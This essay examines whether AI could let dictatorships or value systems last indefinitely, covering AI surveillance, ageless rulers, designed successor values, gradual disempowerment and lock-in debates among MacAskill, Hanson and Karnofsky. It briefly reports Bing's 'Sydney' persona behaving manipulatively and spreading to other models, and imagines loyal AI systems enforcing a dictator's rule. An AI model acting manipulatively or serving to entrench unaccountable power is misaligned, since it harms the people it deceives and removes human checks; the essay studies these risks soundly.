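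Iran's experience suggests that identifying dissenters is not enough to enforce a rule if there are too many to punish. Iranian police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves, but many women kept going out uncovered.

If the results of monitoring became public, as those of Iran's 2023 government survey did, they could instead show disbelievers how many others agreed with them. Independent researchers could also use AI to estimate opinion from public posts, though frightened people would post little that was honest. Whether AI keeps disbelief hidden therefore depends mainly on who controls the results. These are mostly inferences from Kuran's model, since little direct evidence exists yet.

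### Rulers who don't grow old

If AI speeds up medical research enough to stop ageing, a creed that depends on one ruler could last much longer. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter on totalitarianism, Caplan noted that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. He considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in both countries. He has also estimated an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

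Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He told Wiblin that he had used databases of political leaders to model how much ageing adds to a ruler's risk of losing power. He estimated that without ageing, authoritarian rulers would have stayed in power for four more years on average, compared with a current average of 12 years or more. Few die of natural causes in office, because their associates usually remove them first. The model was informal and described in an interview, so its details are hard to check.

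The two estimates are less contradictory than they look. An average gain of four years could mean that every dictator gained four years, or that 98 out of 100 gained nothing and the other two gained 200 years each. Caplan's claim is about Stalin, who had already killed most of his potential rivals. Past data also can't show how long such a ruler would last at 150.

Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

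Sandberg's estimate also reflects a world in which dictators need human guards, ministers and generals. If loyal AI systems replaced these people, dictators would be much less likely to lose power to their own associates. Old age would then account for more of the remaining danger, so ending aging would matter more than his four-year estimate suggests.

### A shared code with no ruler

Many dominant value systems have no central authority that can punish every doubter. Courts can protect a liberal code of individual rights for a while, but it can last only if each new generation accepts it. Much of the change in such a code happens as younger generations replace older ones, so the lifespans of ordinary people matter as well as those of leaders.

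In a population of constant size, if nobody changes their mind, support for a code changes each year by

(support among new adults − support among those who die) / years of adult life.

Suppose 80% of adults support the code, but only 20% of the people who reach adulthood from now on do. If adult life lasts 60 years, support falls by one point a year. If it lasts 120 years, support falls by half a point a year, because half as many adults are replaced each year. The last column of the table shows what would happen if nobody died and as many young people reached adulthood each year as in the first case.

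| Years later | 60 years of adult life | 120 years of adult life | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 60 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Even if nobody died, newcomers would outnumber the original adults after 60 years. But the population would have tripled after 120 years, and that growth can't continue forever. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a society without death might quickly run out of room. Few new people would then arrive, and support would stay near 80% unless adults changed their minds.

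Doubling lifespans halves the pace of change only when there is a single shift between generations, as in the table. In a long decline, each generation believes less than the one before, so longer lives also widen the gap between the people who die and those who replace them. Suppose support among new adults falls by half a point every year. Once the population has adjusted to longer lives, average support also falls by half a point a year, whether adult life lasts 60 years or 120. But with the longer lives, the average reflects what new adults thought 60 years ago instead of 30, so the decline would be delayed by about a generation.

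People might also change their minds more often over a longer life. American generations have become less religious even within ordinary lifespans, but there is no evidence of what happens at 150 because nobody has lived that long. Sandberg doubts that older societies are necessarily more rigid, since northern Europe doesn't seem more rigid to him than some African countries where people die younger. These countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. If people did hold on to jobs and influence for too long, he suggests term limits, perhaps of a century.

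### Choosing the next generation's values

People might also stop generational change by deciding what their successors will value. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects most new minds created after advanced AI arrives to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. With enough biological knowledge, parents might be able to do the same for their children. British parents could then pass on all of their religiosity instead of about half.

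MacAskill points out that a dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to approve of him. A society without a dictator could also fix its moral views in place, including its mistakes, if each generation designed the next to agree with it. In an interview recorded in February 2026 and published by Wiblin, MacAskill warned against making today's best guesses permanent for this reason.

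Parents would still have to want their children to share their values, and even among Britons who care about religion, most don't make teaching it a priority. Lukewarm parents with complete control over their children's beliefs might choose tolerance or honesty instead of religion, so technology that gave them this control could end a religion faster than ordinary upbringing does.

MacAskill also expects people to become able to edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself permanently certain that his religion was true, and others might follow under pressure from their community. An irreversible edit would be a very convincing display of commitment, so it might also persuade doubters.

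### Beliefs that no longer need people

A value system might also last without a ruler or new human believers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, much as living things do. So far, all of them have needed human hosts. This gave an advantage to beliefs that helped people, and it limited the damage from harmful ones, because communities that ruined themselves lost out to others. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbids sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

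AI could let an ideology keep spreading even after it destroyed its human followers. AI systems already write songs, essays and stories, and they could increasingly choose what other AI systems read and learn from. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on. AI could also produce and test new ideologies faster than people learn to resist them.

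Their main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became part of the data that companies use to train newer models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting. Companies now also train their public chatbots not to behave like it. The case is weak evidence that an ideology could spread without human help.

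Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture thrives but has less and less influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists reach wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. A religion could similarly keep its members and its music while AI systems made most of the important decisions.

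In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, people would notice the change, interpret it and organise against it, and the resulting conflict could slow or reverse it. The history of religion offers some support, since many Americans stopped calling themselves religious when they came to dislike the religious right.

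Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses that resist AI to lose to competitors that adopt it, and the winners to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Their cultural argument therefore depends heavily on AI also displacing people from work and government. If people kept control of the computers and the money, they could switch off AI systems that spread a harmful ideology.

### Can anything stay the same for that long?

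Rulers wouldn't need to start with a perfect plan for staying in power. MacAskill argues that a government might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls.

If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If that risk starts at 10% and halves every period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. So its risk per year has to fall faster than the periods lengthen, and no past regime has managed that for long.

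The economist Robin Hanson argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that immortality does not keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it changes and tends to stop working properly over time. An immortal being also wouldn't necessarily take over the world, since many such beings could compete. Hanson thinks only an AI that improved itself extremely fast could become dominant enough to lock in its values, and he doubts this will happen.

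Finnveden and colleagues' proposals for fresh copies and constant testing, published a year later, partly answer the point about drifting values. Most organisations change because new people join them and the world around them changes, and an institution made up of resettable AI systems could avoid much of that change. But an institution that refuses to adapt is likely to fall behind rivals that do, so it could safely do so only if it had no serious rivals. Hanson's doubts about dominance are therefore harder to answer.

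Karnofsky also thinks technology is less likely to remove rivalry between societies than any other source of change. Better medicine and surveillance could make a society stable from within, but other societies could still attack it. He suggests this danger might end if whoever first developed AI that automates research gained a lead equivalent to centuries of progress, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved much easier to defend than to attack. He also describes a future in which competition continues but has predictable results, because the hardest-working and most aggressive groups end up nearly everywhere. He calls himself "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in.

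MacAskill thinks that several powers could each become permanent, with AI systems enforcing the treaties between them. Citizens of these powers might still be able to compare their own system with others, as East Germans did with the West. Such comparison is one of the old causes of disbelief, and it would remain unless the rulers cut off contact, designed their citizens' values or no longer cared what they thought.

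MacAskill also argues that societies start out flexible and later become rigid. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, treats this as one of three contentious claims in his book. Christianity in Europe gives a reason to doubt it, because the religion was dominant for more than a thousand years before people began to abandon it in large numbers. But those churches could not choose the next generation's values or replace their human enforcers.

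MacAskill would like strong international institutions to keep any one value system from taking over while people think carefully about what they want. Hanson answers that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself lock values in.
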